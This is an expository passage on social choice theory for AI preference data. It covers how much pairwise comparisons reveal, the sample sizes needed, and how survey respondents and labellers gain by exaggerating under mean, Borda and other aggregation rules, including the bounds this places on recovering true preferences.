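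Preference datasets often don't record which answers came from the same person. A respondent may judge hundreds of pairs, but without that record the developer has to analyse the answers as if each came from a different person. Storing an anonymous ID with each respondent's answers would take almost no extra work.

### How many answers are enough

Real respondents rarely answer the same question twice, and if they did, they might remember their first answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, ask what a developer can learn from one or two different comparisons per person.

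In their model, each reply has d numerical features, and each respondent has a weight for each feature. Her utility from a reply is the weighted sum of its features. For example, a respondent might give caution a weight of 0.6 and warmth a weight of 0.8. If one reply is 1 point more cautious than another but half a point colder, it gives her 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 more utility, so she chooses it. The squares of each person's weights must add up to 1, as 0.36 and 0.64 do here. The model also assumes that the developer can sample people at random from the population and find pairs of replies that differ in any direction, such as "much more cautious and slightly colder".

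Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the population's average weights. The developer gives each respondent a pair of replies that differ in a random direction, records that direction if she prefers the first reply, and records zero if she prefers the second. Averaged over all directions, a respondent's record points the same way as her weights, because the components perpendicular to her weights cancel. The length of this average is a fixed fraction of the length of her weights, 1/π for two features. Averaging the records over the population and dividing by this fraction gives the average weights, and from those the average utility of any reply. Getting within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ takes a manageable number of respondents, proportional to (d/ε²) log(1/δ).

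One comparison per person does not show how much people differ. For example, half of one population might want more caution and half less, while nobody cares about warmth. Another population might be split the same way over warmth, while nobody cares about caution. Every comparison that differs in both features splits 50–50 in both populations, so the developer cannot tell which feature people disagree about. A very cautious reply would please half of the first population and displease the other half, but the second population would not care.

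With two comparisons per person, the developer can distinguish people who care only about caution from people who care only about warmth. In both comparisons, the first reply is much more cautious than the second, but it is slightly warmer in one comparison and slightly colder in the other. People who care only about caution will choose the first reply both times if they prefer more caution, or the second both times if they prefer less. People who care only about warmth will choose the first reply in one comparison and the second in the other.

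Ge and colleagues show that asking each person two comparisons, with all possible pairs covered across the sample, identifies the entire distribution of weights. They use the distribution's *moments*, which are averages of products of weights. The second moment averages products of two weights and measures spread, and higher moments describe finer detail, such as how common extreme views are. One answer per person is enough to estimate the average of combinations of weights that change sign when all of a person's preferences are reversed. Multiplying two such combinations gives one that keeps its sign, and estimating its average requires two answers from the same person. Together, these averages determine every moment, and therefore the distribution.

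Even when a distribution can be identified in principle, estimating it may require an impractically large sample. For the second moment, two comparisons per person work well, and the required sample again grows roughly in proportion to d/ε². For higher moments, the guarantee becomes very weak. With ten features, the guaranteed sample size for the fourth moment is proportional to about 156,000 if each person makes four comparisons, but to 11^14, or about 380 trillion, if each makes two. These are upper limits, so a better method might need far fewer people, but language models' representations have many more than ten features. A developer who wants to learn more than the average and the spread would do better to ask each person for more comparisons.

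Instead of asking for a second comparison, the developer can ask whether a respondent *strongly* prefers the first reply, meaning that its advantage exceeds some fixed threshold. One answer per person then identifies the entire distribution for almost any threshold. Ge and colleagues give no sample size for this method, and they acknowledge that getting people to report the strength of their preferences is not simple in practice. All respondents would need to mean the same thing by "strongly".

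### Strength of preference

Even when the developer wants only the average utility of each reply, comparisons may not be enough to estimate it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice becomes nearly certain once the gap in utility is large. Someone with a gap of 5 in favour of A chooses A 99.3% of the time, and someone with a gap of 10 does so 99.995% of the time. The second person has twice the gap, but the two are practically indistinguishable in a single comparison.

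Two populations can therefore give the same answers even though different replies would be better for them on average. In one, everyone slightly prefers A to B, with a utility gap of 0.41, and chooses A 60% of the time. In the other, two thirds of the people have a gap of 2.2 in favour of A and choose it 90% of the time, while one third have a gap of 10 in favour of B and almost never choose A. This also gives 60% of answers for A, because 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, but the average gap in the second population is about 1.9 in favour of B. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist unless the probability of choosing a reply rises linearly with the utility gap.

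This is consistent with the proof that one comparison per person is enough to find the reply with the highest average utility, because the proof assumes that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. Comparisons across many features show how strongly a respondent feels about caution relative to her other concerns, such as how much warmth she would give up for a little more caution. They cannot show whether she cares more about the whole matter than her neighbour does. Ge and colleagues settle that in advance by giving everyone weights of the same total size. This is defensible, and similar to giving each person one vote, but it is an assumption about how to compare people, not something learned from their answers.

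Asking the same people many times would show how strong their preferences are only if the Bradley–Terry model were right about why they are inconsistent. The model treats rare lapses as a sign of a strong preference. A respondent with a gap of 5 picks the worse reply about once in 150 comparisons, and one with a gap of 10 about once in 22,000, so measuring strong preferences this way would take far too many questions. Some people are also more careful than others, and a careful respondent with a mild preference would look like a careless one with a strong preference. Response times may give some information about strength, since how long people take to choose can depend on how close the options seem to them.

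Halpern and colleagues also review how much this ignorance can reduce average utility in the worst case. They put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and write η for how sharply her choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large and the developer always gives the Borda winner, another reply can have about η times the average utility for some populations. The worst-case ratio may be higher, but it never exceeds a constant multiple of η². No rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about η/2. A *maximal lottery* achieves this by choosing among the replies at random, with probabilities set so that no other reply or mixture would win more than half the time against it. The remaining loss comes from what the respondents were asked, so no method of combining their answers can remove it.

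### How large the sample must be

Sample size still matters for what comparisons do reveal. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, works out how many answers a developer needs when there are too many people and questions to ask everyone everything. Each question has two possible answers. The data are randomly drawn pairs of a person and a question, along with the person's answer. The developer has a set of possible policies, each specifying an answer to every question, and picks the one that matches the most answers in the sample.

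Having many policies to choose from creates a risk of overfitting, because with enough of them, one will match the sample well by luck and the population badly. Qiu measures the variety of available policies by their *VC dimension*, a quantity from machine learning theory. It is the largest number of issues for which the policies include every possible combination of answers. If the developer can only set a level of risk above which the assistant refuses all requests, the VC dimension is 1, because no such cut-off can refuse the safer of two requests and answer the riskier one. If the developer can decide separately on 50 types of request, the VC dimension is 50.

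Qiu shows that (c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) answers are enough, where V is the VC dimension and c is an unspecified constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's rate of agreement in the sample is then within ε of its rate in the population, and the chosen policy is within 2ε of the best available. The formula does not depend on the population's size. For ε and δ of 0.05, moving from a single cut-off to 50 separate decisions multiplies the required sample by about 80. The draws must be independent, so 100 people who answer 100 questions each don't count as 10,000 answers.

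This guarantee concerns agreement, which counts every answer equally however strongly the respondent feels. A policy of always giving reply A agrees with half the answers in both the undecided and the divided population, and a large sample will estimate that share very accurately. For issues with three or more possible answers, Qiu also proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which states that no rule for combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Choosing a rule for such issues therefore involves a trade-off that no amount of data can settle. The analysis takes the answers as given, and Qiu lists incentive compatibility, or whether respondents have reason to answer honestly, among the properties it does not study.

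A developer who dislikes the Borda ranking of the nurse's three replies can apply a different rule to the same answers, which already show that 60% prefer the frank reply to each alternative. But to distinguish indifference from division, or a mild preference from a strong one, the developer has to ask a different question. Honest answers on a slider reveal division, because people who disagree report different ideal points. They don't show how much a respondent whose ideal point is 0.7 would mind an assistant set at 0.5. The developer could ask her that too, but if stronger feelings count for more, she has a reason to overstate hers.

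## Why respondents gain by exaggerating

Under the mean rule, a respondent can gain by overstating her view even when the developer asks only for her ideal point and gives every answer the same weight. How much she should exaggerate depends on how many others answer and what they report.

### The best report under the mean rule

Suppose n people answer the caution question, and one of them has ideal point t. If the other n − 1 reports add up to S and she reports x, the outcome is (S + x)/n. She wants the outcome to equal t, so her best report is x = nt − S. If that number lies outside the scale, her best report is the end nearest to it, because every step toward that end brings the outcome closer to t.

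The formula is easier to interpret in terms of m, the average of the others' reports. Since S = (n − 1)m, her best report is

x = t + (n − 1)(t − m).

When the outcome is the average of n reports, a respondent can bring it to her ideal point by reporting that point plus n − 1 times the gap between it and the others' average. If nine other people average 0.5, a respondent with an ideal point of 0.52 should report 0.52 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.70, which makes the outcome exactly 0.52. A respondent at 0.6 would have to report 1.5, but the slider stops at 1, so she reports 1 and gets 0.55. An honest report would have given 0.51. If the others average 0.8 instead, the same respondent should report 0, as though she wanted the assistant to answer every request, even though she wants it to be fairly cautious.

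Honesty is best for a respondent only if the others' reports already average her ideal point t, or if t is at the end of the scale she wants to push the average towards. When nine others average 0.5, her best report is strictly between 0 and 1 only if t is between 0.45 and 0.55. That range is 1/n wide, or 0.0001 with 10,000 respondents. In a large survey, each person can gain very little by exaggerating, but almost everyone's best report is still 0 or 1.

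A respondent may adjust her report partly in response to other people's misreports. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, separate the exaggeration she would need even if everyone else were honest from the *counter-exaggeration* that offsets what the others do. On the caution scale, the first part is n times the gap between her ideal point and the honest mean, and the second is the total amount by which the others' reports fall short of their ideal points. Suppose again that three people have ideal points of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, so the honest mean is 0.5. If the other two are honest, a respondent at 0.6 should add 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and report 0.9. If the person at 0.3 instead reports 0, she should add another 0.3. That would take her to 1.2, above the scale's maximum, so she reports 1.

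### Two people on a scale from 0 to 6

Wu and colleagues begin with two people who each report a number from 0 to 6, and the outcome is the average. Each person's best report is twice their own ideal point minus the other's report. Suppose Ann wants 2 and Ben wants 5. If both are honest, the outcome is 3.5. Ann's best reply to Ben's 5 would be −1, so she reports 0 and the outcome falls to 2.5. Ben would now like to report 10, so he reports 6 and the outcome rises to 3. Ann would like to go lower, but she is already at 0.

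The reports 0 and 6 are the only equilibrium here, as they are whenever one person's ideal point is below 3 and the other's is above it. Neither person gets their ideal outcome, and Ben is worse off than when both were honest, because the outcome is now 2 points from his ideal instead of 1.5. But if he alone went back to reporting 5, the outcome would drop to 2.5, which is even farther from his ideal.

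The outcome is different if both ideal points are below 3. Suppose Ann wants 1 and Ben wants 2. Ann reports 0, Ben reports 4, and the outcome is 2, which is what Ben wants. Ann can't report a number lower than 0. Ben gets his way because his ideal point is closer to the middle, but he has to report a number in the upper half of the scale when his true preference is in the lower half.

In a *pure* equilibrium, each person gives one definite report instead of choosing among several at random. Wu and colleagues prove that if everyone's ideal point is different, then in any pure equilibrium at most one person reports a value strictly inside the scale. A person whose report is inside the scale can move the outcome slightly in either direction. She would lower her report if the outcome were above her ideal point and raise it if the outcome were below, so in equilibrium the outcome must equal her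 ideal point. Because ideal points differ, this can be true of at most one person. The same argument works for a weighted average, in which some people have more influence than others.

Wu and colleagues show that an equilibrium always exists by constructing a single function of all the reports, called a *potential*. For the mean rule it is φ = M² − (2/n)(t₁x₁ + … + tₙxₙ), where M is the mean report and tᵢ and xᵢ are the ideal point and report of person i. Whenever one person changes her report, φ changes by exactly as much as the squared distance between the outcome and her ideal point. When φ is at its lowest, nobody can gain by changing her own report, so the reports form an equilibrium. Because φ is shaped like a bowl and the scale has ends, it always has a lowest value. If the bottom of the bowl is flat, there are infinitely many equilibria. For example, if Ann and Ben both want 3, any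 two reports that average 3 form an equilibrium.

People who compare outputs can exaggerate too. Wu and colleagues simulated two such labellers on a scale from −1 to 1, with ideal points of −0.1 and 0.3. Each labelled 10,000 pairs of responses, with randomness following the Bradley–Terry model, and the training algorithm fitted a single ideal point to all the labels. When both labellers were honest, the result was 0.103, close to their average of 0.1. The first labeller then relabelled her pairs as someone at −0.536 would, which moved the result to −0.101, close to her true ideal point. The second responded by labelling as if her ideal point were 1, and the first then went to −1. Neither could then gain by changing again, and the result was 0.024. The simulated labellers could see each other's data and rerun the training before choosing their labels, which real labellers usually can't.

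### Larger groups and less knowledge

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, describe what each person reports in equilibrium. On a single scale, everyone whose ideal point is below a certain cut-off reports the bottom of the scale, everyone above it reports the top, and anyone exactly at it reports whatever makes the outcome equal to the cut-off. Suppose five people have ideal points of 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9 on the caution scale. In equilibrium they report 0, 0, 0.25, 1 and 1, which average 0.45. The other four reports average 0.5, so the person in the middle reports 0.25 to bring the outcome down to her ideal point. All five misreport, yet the outcome is close to 0.47, the mean of their ideal points.

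If people report on several scales at once, such as caution and warmth, each scale has its own equilibrium, and Li and colleagues solve for each one separately. Suppose two people want the same level of warmth, but one wants a caution level below the middle of the scale and the other wants one above it. They will report opposite extremes on caution, while on warmth any pair of reports whose average is the level they both want is an equilibrium.

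The analysis so far assumes that everyone knows everyone else's ideal point, which is unrealistic for a survey. Li and colleagues also consider people who know only their own ideal point and the distribution from which the others' are drawn. Such a person bases her report on what she expects the others to report on average. As long as her best report is inside the scale, it rises n times as much as her ideal point does. In a weighted average, the multiplier is 1 divided by her weight, so people with the smallest weights exaggerate the most.

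Suppose ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and everyone has the same weight. With two respondents, anyone below 0.25 reports 0, anyone above 0.75 reports 1, and a person in between with ideal point t reports 2t − 0.5. With ten respondents, only those between 0.45 and 0.55 report anything other than 0 or 1, which is about one person in ten. So even when people don't know one another's views, they exaggerate almost as much as they can.

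### Changing the ends of the scale

When Ann wants 2 and Ben wants 5, they stop at reports of 0 and 6 only because the scale ends there. If the scale had no limits, Ann would report −1, Ben would answer with 11, Ann with −7, Ben with 17, and so on forever. Rausser and colleagues prove that their own model likewise has no pure equilibrium if people may report any number.

Rausser and colleagues find that offering a narrower scale, which a developer might do to reduce exaggeration, does not improve the outcome in the situation they study, where people hold separate pieces of information and a decision-maker averages their reports. One of their examples is a company board whose members each assess a different aspect of a project. Each member wants the board's decision to reflect the true average rating plus or minus some personal bias, which the other members know.

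For example, a board of three might average its members' reported ratings, with each true rating equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1. An enthusiast wants the result to be 1/12 above the true average, a sceptic wants it 1/12 below, and a neutral member wants the true average itself. The enthusiast's best strategy is to add a full point to her true rating. Reports are limited to the same scale, so she reports 1 whenever her true rating is 0 or higher. The sceptic does the opposite, and the neutral member reports honestly. Of the point the enthusiast adds, 3 × 1/12 = 0.25 serves her own bias, and the other 0.75 offsets what she expects the sceptic to subtract.

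If the board widens the scale to run from −2 to 2, the enthusiast adds 2 points instead of 1 and the sceptic subtracts 2. Their extra points cancel, so the average is the same as before for every combination of true ratings. The enthusiast still reports the top of the scale whenever her true rating is 0 or higher. This still harms the decision, because she gives the same report for a true rating of 0.1 as for 0.9.

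Making the scale narrower than the range of true ratings does harm. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, the neutral member has to enter 0.5 when her true rating is 0.8. This harms her colleagues as much as it harms her, since they all want the decision to depend on the true average. These results assume that the biases balance and that both ends of the scale move by the same amount.

Moving only one end of the scale can change who gets the result they want. If Ann and Ben, who want 2 and 5, report on a scale from 0 to 12, Ann still reports 0 but Ben can now report 10, and the outcome is 5, as Ben wants. Rausser and colleagues prove that when a scale has a bottom but no top that anyone reaches, the person who wants the highest result gets it on average and everyone else reports too low. A developer uses such a scale when asking how many warnings an assistant should give, since answers can't go below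 zero but have no natural maximum.

### Averaging the preferences of two groups

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton study the proposal to automate driving decisions by averaging the weights of Moral Machine respondents. They assume a population of two groups, with identical preferences within each group. They represent each group's preferences as an arrow whose direction shows the relative importance of each feature. All reported arrows have the same length, so a group cannot gain influence by claiming to care more. The car follows the direction of the average arrow.

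The researchers measure how often the majority and the minority each win when they disagree about a dilemma. Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins a smaller share of these disputes than its share of the population. Suppose 70% of people care only about saving the most lives and 30% care only about sparing the young, so that the arrows representing their preferences are at right angles. The average arrow then lies 23 degrees from the majority's. If dilemmas vary equally in all directions, the minority wins 23/90 of the disputes, or about 26%. If the arrows were 150 degrees apart, it would win only about 13%, because the minority's arrow would mostly shorten the average arrow instead of turning it.

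The majority can do better by misreporting. In this example, its true weights are 1 for the number of lives and 0 for youth. If it instead reports about 0.90 for lives and −0.43 for youth, as though it preferred to spare the old, its negative weight on youth cancels the minority's positive one, since 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0. The car then considers only the number of lives, so the majority wins every dispute. The minority has no better reply, because its report is an arrow at right angles to the average, which already turns the average as far toward youth as possible.

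The majority provably wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can submit a report that makes the average arrow point in the majority's true direction, so it would change its report if the average pointed anywhere else.

Sometimes there is no pure equilibrium. A minority with a share α of the population can turn the average arrow away from the one the majority reports by up to arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 25 degrees for a minority of 30%. That minority can therefore always get a result within 155 degrees of its own true arrow. If the groups' true arrows are further apart than that, the minority will not accept the majority's true direction and the majority will not accept any other, so at least one group always has a reason to change its report. For a minority of 45%, the threshold falls to about 125 degrees, so instability is most likely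 when the groups are similar in size and want nearly opposite things.

The model treats each group as a single player, but the researchers argue informally that its members need not collude. They all want the same result, so none gains by departing from the report that is best for the group. This does not explain how millions of separate respondents would settle on that report, particularly when the majority has to offset the minority by just the right amount.

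### Misreporting a ranking

Replacing the average with a ranking does not necessarily remove the incentive to misreport. The usual way of fitting a reward model ranks replies by the Borda count. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) call this the most notable case of developers adopting a voting rule without intending to.

Suppose 100 people rank three replies, A, B and C, and each ranking gives 2 points to the first reply, 1 to the second and none to the third. 51 people prefer them in the order A, B, C, and the other 49 in the order B, A, C. If everyone reports honestly, A wins with 51 × 2 + 49 = 151 points against 149 for B. But if the 49 report B, C, A instead, A drops to 102 points, B still has 149, and B wins. C gets 49 points, although everybody considers it the worst reply.

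| Reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 151 | 149 | 0 |
| The 49 report B, C, A | 102 | 149 | 49 |
| The 51 also report A, C, B | 102 | 98 | 100 |

The 49 respondents never misreport how B compares with another reply. If the developer collected pairwise choices instead of rankings, these respondents could truthfully choose B over both A and C, and would have to lie only when comparing A with C. A developer who checked only the comparisons involving B would find no false answers.

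Three people are enough to change the winner. Each person who moves A from second place to last lowers A's score by 1 point, so three of them bring it down to 148 and B wins by a point. One person acting alone can't change the winner, because A would still lead by 150 to 149. The honest rankings are therefore an equilibrium, but a small group can change the result by acting together. A slider has no such threshold, because every report moves the mean a little. The same is true of RLHF, where even one labeller's choices shift the scores slightly.

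The supporters of A can retaliate by moving B to last place. If all 51 do so, A wins again with 102 points. But C, the reply that everyone likes least, comes second with 100 points because both sides ranked it above their main rival.

### What respondents must know and want

These models differ in what they assume about the respondents.

| Model | What respondents know | What they want |
|---|---|---|
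| Averaged reports, known ideal points | Everyone's ideal point and influence | An outcome close to their own ideal point |
| Averaged reports, unknown ideal points | Their own ideal point and the distribution of the others' | The smallest expected squared distance from it |
| Averaged ratings from a board | Their own information, the distribution of the others' and everyone's bias | The true average plus their own bias |
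| Averaged weights in two groups | The sizes of the groups and the direction of the average | To win as many disputes as possible |
| Borda count | Which replies are close rivals, and whether enough others will join in | A win for their favourite reply |

In the first model, respondents need to know less if they take turns revising their reports. A respondent who knows n, her own last report and the current average can calculate the sum of the others' reports, and from that her best report, without knowing anyone else's ideal point. Wu and colleagues show that such revisions lead to an equilibrium as long as no two people revise at the same time. A developer who publishes a running average and lets people change their answers would give them all the information they need.

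Most surveys accept one answer per person and publish nothing until the end, but in a survey of 10,000, a respondent hardly needs to calculate anything. Unless her ideal point is extremely close to the expected outcome, she only has to guess whether the others' answers will make the outcome too high or too low for her, and then choose the opposite end of the scale. Someone who wants as much caution as possible doesn't have to guess, because reporting 1 is best for her whatever the others do.

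The assumption about motives is harder to defend. All five models assume that people care only about the result, not about telling the truth. With 10,000 respondents, a person at 0.7 who reports 1 moves the mean by 0.00003, so even a slight dislike of giving a false answer could outweigh the gain. Rausser and colleagues acknowledge that many people, perhaps most, do not act strategically when they review products online or evaluate their teachers, and they also analyse a version of their model in which some people always report truthfully. Truthful respondents give the others no exaggeration to counter, but the others can still gain by exaggerating. Even if everyone else is honest, a respondent whose ideal point is 0.1 above the honest mean must add n × 0.1 to her report to move the mean to that point, so in any survey of ten or more people she should report the top of the scale.

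## Whether a larger sample recovers the true preferences

In a large survey under the mean rule, nearly everyone who cares only about the outcome reports 0 or 1, the two ends of the scale. How much of F the developer can recover from these reports depends on what led people to choose one end over the other.

### The outcome when everyone exaggerates

Suppose the population is large and F is continuous, so that no single value is the ideal point of a sizeable share of people. Let m be the outcome. Everyone whose ideal point is above m wants more caution and reports 1, and everyone whose ideal point is below m reports 0. The mean of these reports is the share of people who report 1, which is also the share of people with ideal points above m. The outcome therefore satisfies

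m = 1 − F(m).

As m rises from 0 to 1, the left side rises from 0 to 1 and the right side falls from 1 to 0, so the two sides are equal at exactly one value of m. If ideal points are spread evenly over the scale, F(m) = m and the outcome is 0.5, which is also the true mean. If low ideal points are more common, with F(x) = 2x − x², the true mean is 0.33 but the outcome is 0.38. People who want more caution than the outcome are on average further from their end of the scale than the others are from theirs, so they have more room to exaggerate.

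Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that the equilibrium outcome of a survey with n randomly drawn respondents converges to this value as n grows. For any n, the outcome is the median of the n ideal points and the n − 1 fractions 1/n, 2/n, ..., (n − 1)/n. For five people at 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.9, the fractions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the median is 0.45. Renault and Trannoy also allow respondents to have different weights, as when an analyst weights a survey. The right side of the equation is then the share of the total weight that belongs to people above m. In earlier work they found the same limit for respondents who don't know one another's ideal points.

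Their real examples come from taxation. French firms had to pay a training tax, which raised about €2 billion in 2011, but each firm could divide its payment among schools and training programmes as it liked. Each firm's division was in effect a vote on how to divide the total, weighted by its tax bill. Firms, especially small ones, typically gave everything to one institution. This fits the prediction, although small firms might also do it to save paperwork.

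### Two populations with the same answers

If 60% of people report 1 and 40% report 0, the outcome is 0.6 and the equation gives F(0.6) = 0.4. The developer learns that 40% of people want a caution level of 0.6 or less. The reports don't show where those people's ideal points lie between 0 and 0.6, or where the other 60% lie between 0.6 and 1.

Populations with different true means can submit the same reports, as an example constructed for this text shows. In a low-caution population, 60% of people have an ideal point of 0.65 and 40% have one of 0. In a high-caution population, 60% have an ideal point of 1 and 40% have one of 0.55. In both, the 60% want more than 0.6 and report 1, while the 40% want less and report 0. The outcome is 0.6 in both, and nobody can gain by changing her report. But the true mean is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.39 in the low-caution population and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.55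 = 0.82 in the high-caution one.

A developer who wanted to correct the outcome would have to lower it by 0.21 for one population and raise it by 0.22 for the other. The developer also couldn't tell from the reports who misreported, because the honest respondents were those who answered 0 in the low-caution population and those who answered 1 in the high-caution population.

With a million respondents, the standard error of the share reporting 1 is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000,000), or about 0.0005. The developer would know that 60% of people reported 1, to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but that precision would not help the developer tell which population had answered.

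### Bounds on the true mean

The reports do exclude some populations. A share m of people have ideal points above m, so they contribute at least m × m to the true mean. The rest contribute at least 0, so the true mean is at least m². It is highest if everyone above m has an ideal point of 1 and everyone else is as close to m as possible. The first group then contributes m and the others (1 − m) × m, which together make 2m − m². The true mean therefore satisfies

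m² ≤ true mean ≤ 2m − m².

For an outcome of 0.6, the bounds are 0.36 and 0.84. The two example populations come close to them, and would come closer if we moved the ideal points of 0.65 and 0.55 towards 0.6. No tighter bounds are possible without further assumptions, so the true mean is partially identified in Manski's sense. The gap between the bounds is 2m(1 − m), which is largest when the outcome is in the middle of the scale. The true mean could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 if the outcome is 0.5, but only from 0.81 to 0.99 if the outcome is 0.9.

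A developer who cares about the median learns little more. If the outcome is 0.6, fewer than half of people want 0.6 or less, so the median ideal point is above 0.6. That median is 0.65 in the low-caution population and 1 in the high-caution one.

Renault and Trannoy derive the same two inequalities in a proof, but they ask the opposite question: how far strategic voting can move the outcome from a given true mean. Solving the inequalities for the outcome m shows that it lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ when the true mean is μ. If the true mean is 0.5, the outcome is between 0.29 and 0.71.

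They consider this fairly reassuring, because the median can be anywhere from 0 to 1 when the true mean is 0.5. In a polarised population, the median rule may pick one of the extremes, while the mean rule gives a compromise even if everyone exaggerates. They show that for true means between 0.25 and 0.75, the range of possible outcomes is narrower under strategic averaging than under the median rule. For a particular population, the median can still be closer to the true mean than the strategic outcome is. In their example, 60% of people are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and the other 40% are all at 0.4. The true mean is 0.28, the median is 0.33 and the strategic outcome is 0.4.

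Their introduction states that strategic voting can move the outcome from the true mean by at most 0.21. That limit applies when the true mean is 0.5, but their bounds allow slightly more for some other true means. For example, if half of people have an ideal point of 0 and the other half are just above 0.5, the true mean is about 0.25 and the outcome is 0.5.

Both readings of the inequalities are correct. A distortion of at most 0.25 may be tolerable to someone who has to pick a policy and would otherwise worry that exaggeration could produce almost any result. But a range of 0.36 to 0.84 tells us little about what the population prefers, given that it comes from a million answers.

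### Learning more by changing the rule

Collecting more answers under the same rule would not narrow this range, but changing the rule can. Wu and colleagues allow the outcome to depend partly on a fixed influence that no participant controls. Suppose the developer adds a fixed influence of 1 by setting the caution level halfway between the mean report and 1, and tells respondents so. In the high-caution population, people at 1 still report 1 and people at 0.55 still report 0, so the outcome is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. In the low-caution population, the outcome cannot settle above 0.65, because everybody would then report 0 and it would fall to 0.5. It settles at exactly 0.65, with the people who want that value reporting 0.5 on average. The two populations gave identical answers under the old rule but give different ones under this rule.

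By repeating this with different fixed values and different random samples, the developer could learn F at one point after another. If the fixed value a has nearly all the weight, the outcome is always close to a, and people report 1 if they want more than a and 0 if they want less. The slider has then become a yes-or-no question about whether the assistant should be more cautious than a. However, each sample must believe that its own answers affect a real decision, so the developer would need many decisions to offer, such as settings for different versions of the assistant. (This scheme, too, was worked for this text.)

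### When lying has a cost

So far, respondents have been willing to tell any lie for any gain, and in a large survey the gain is tiny. Suppose a respondent's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and her ideal point t, and that the outcome would be m, somewhere below t, if she were honest. Reporting 1 instead raises the outcome by (1 − t)/n, so her loss falls from (t − m)² to (t − m − (1 − t)/n)². The difference is approximately

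2(t − m)(1 − t)/n.

For a respondent with t = 0.8 when m = 0.6, the gain is about 0.0008 with 100 respondents and 0.000008 with 10,000.

Now suppose she dislikes giving a false answer x, and that this costs her c(x − t)², so that a lie twice as big is four times as unpleasant. She chooses x to minimise the sum of the two losses, (m + (x − t)/n − t)² + c(x − t)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

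x − t = (t − m)/(cn + 1/n),

which is about (t − m)/(cn) when n is large. (This formula and the calculations that follow from it were worked for this text.) Let c be 0.01, which means that a lie of 0.5 bothers her as much as an outcome 0.05 away from her ideal. With 100 respondents, the person at 0.8 exaggerates by about 0.2 and reports almost exactly 1. With 10,000 respondents, she exaggerates by 0.002 and reports 0.802.

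In this case a larger sample does recover the true preferences. If everyone gets the same fixed disutility from lying, however small, exaggeration disappears as n grows and the distribution of reports approaches F. The mean may be right at a smaller n. Each person exaggerates in proportion to the distance between her ideal point and the outcome, so if nobody's report reaches an end of the scale, the upward and downward exaggerations cancel and the outcome equals the true mean.

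In the low-caution population, the misreports don't cancel, because people whose true preference is 0 can't report anything lower. When the cost of lying is c = 0.01, the outcome is 0.49 with 100 respondents and 0.392 with 10,000, compared with a true mean of 0.39. When lying has no cost, the outcome is 0.6 at both sample sizes.

The shape of the cost of lying affects how quickly respondents become honest as the sample grows. Under the squared cost, a very small lie has almost no cost, so nearly everybody tells one. Someone who objects to any false answer, whatever its size, will be completely honest once her gain from lying is smaller than her objection. If the objection is worth 0.0001, the respondent at 0.8 answers honestly in any survey of more than about 800 people.

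However, the result holds only if almost everyone minds lying. If half the people at each ideal point don't mind lying at all, they give answers at the ends of the scale in a survey of any size, while the other half become honest as the survey grows. The outcome for the low-caution population is then 0.5 × 0.39 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.495, however many people answer.

Some people may also enjoy taking a strong stand, and this pleasure doesn't shrink as their influence on the result does. Suppose exaggerating by e gives a person satisfaction of 0.004e, whatever its effect on the outcome, and her dislike of lying subtracts 0.01e², as before. She would exaggerate by about 0.2 even in a survey of a million. Because each respondent has less influence in a large survey than in a small one, the dislike of lying and the enjoyment of exaggerating both matter more there relative to the wish to influence the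 result. We can't tell from theory which of the two is stronger.

### Strategyproofness in the large

Economists who design auctions and school admissions call a rule *strategyproof in the large* if the gain from misreporting disappears as the number of participants grows. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) considers a participant who knows the distribution from which the others' reports are drawn, but not the reports themselves. The rule meets the criterion if, for every distribution that gives each possible report some chance of occurring and for every ε > 0, no misreport gains her more than ε on average once enough people take part.

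The criterion separates two reasons for misreporting. Suppose a government auctions many identical bonds. If each winner pays her own bid, even a bidder too small to affect the market price gains by bidding less than the bonds are worth to her. If all winners pay the same market-clearing price, such a bidder gains nothing by underbidding. The uniform-price auction is therefore strategyproof in the large and the pay-as-bid auction is not, although a bidder big enough to move the price can manipulate either.

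This distinction predicts actual behaviour quite well. Azevedo and Budish review several rules that fail the test, including pay-as-bid auctions and a method for assigning pupils to schools in Boston. For each, they find evidence that participants misreported their preferences and that this harmed efficiency or fairness. The evidence on rules that pass is incomplete but favourable. The Wharton business school adopted one in 2013 to allocate places on its courses. It told its 1,600 students that none of them could influence the prices of courses, so they should report their true preferences.

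It would be tempting to conclude that a survey of 10,000 people is safe for the same reason. Azevedo and Budish prove that a rule is strategyproof in the large if it treats participants alike and nobody ever prefers what another participant receives. The possible gain from misreporting then shrinks roughly as 1/√n or faster. When the result is a single AI policy, everyone receives the same thing, so nobody can envy anybody else. It follows, although Azevedo and Budish don't draw this conclusion, that practically every rule for collective decisions passes if it treats respondents alike. (Their proof assumes a finite number of possible answers and outcomes, so the developer would have to round the result.)

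The mean rule passes this test, but so does an absurd rule that sets the assistant's caution level to 1 minus the mean report. Under that rule, anyone who wants more caution should report wanting less. But in the limit no single report has any effect, so no one can gain by lying alone. Passing the test therefore gives no assurance that people will answer honestly.

A student at Wharton has a private reason to be honest however many students take part, because she gets the wrong courses if she asks for them. A respondent in a large survey gets practically the same assistant whatever she reports, so the rule gives her almost no incentive to lie or to be honest.

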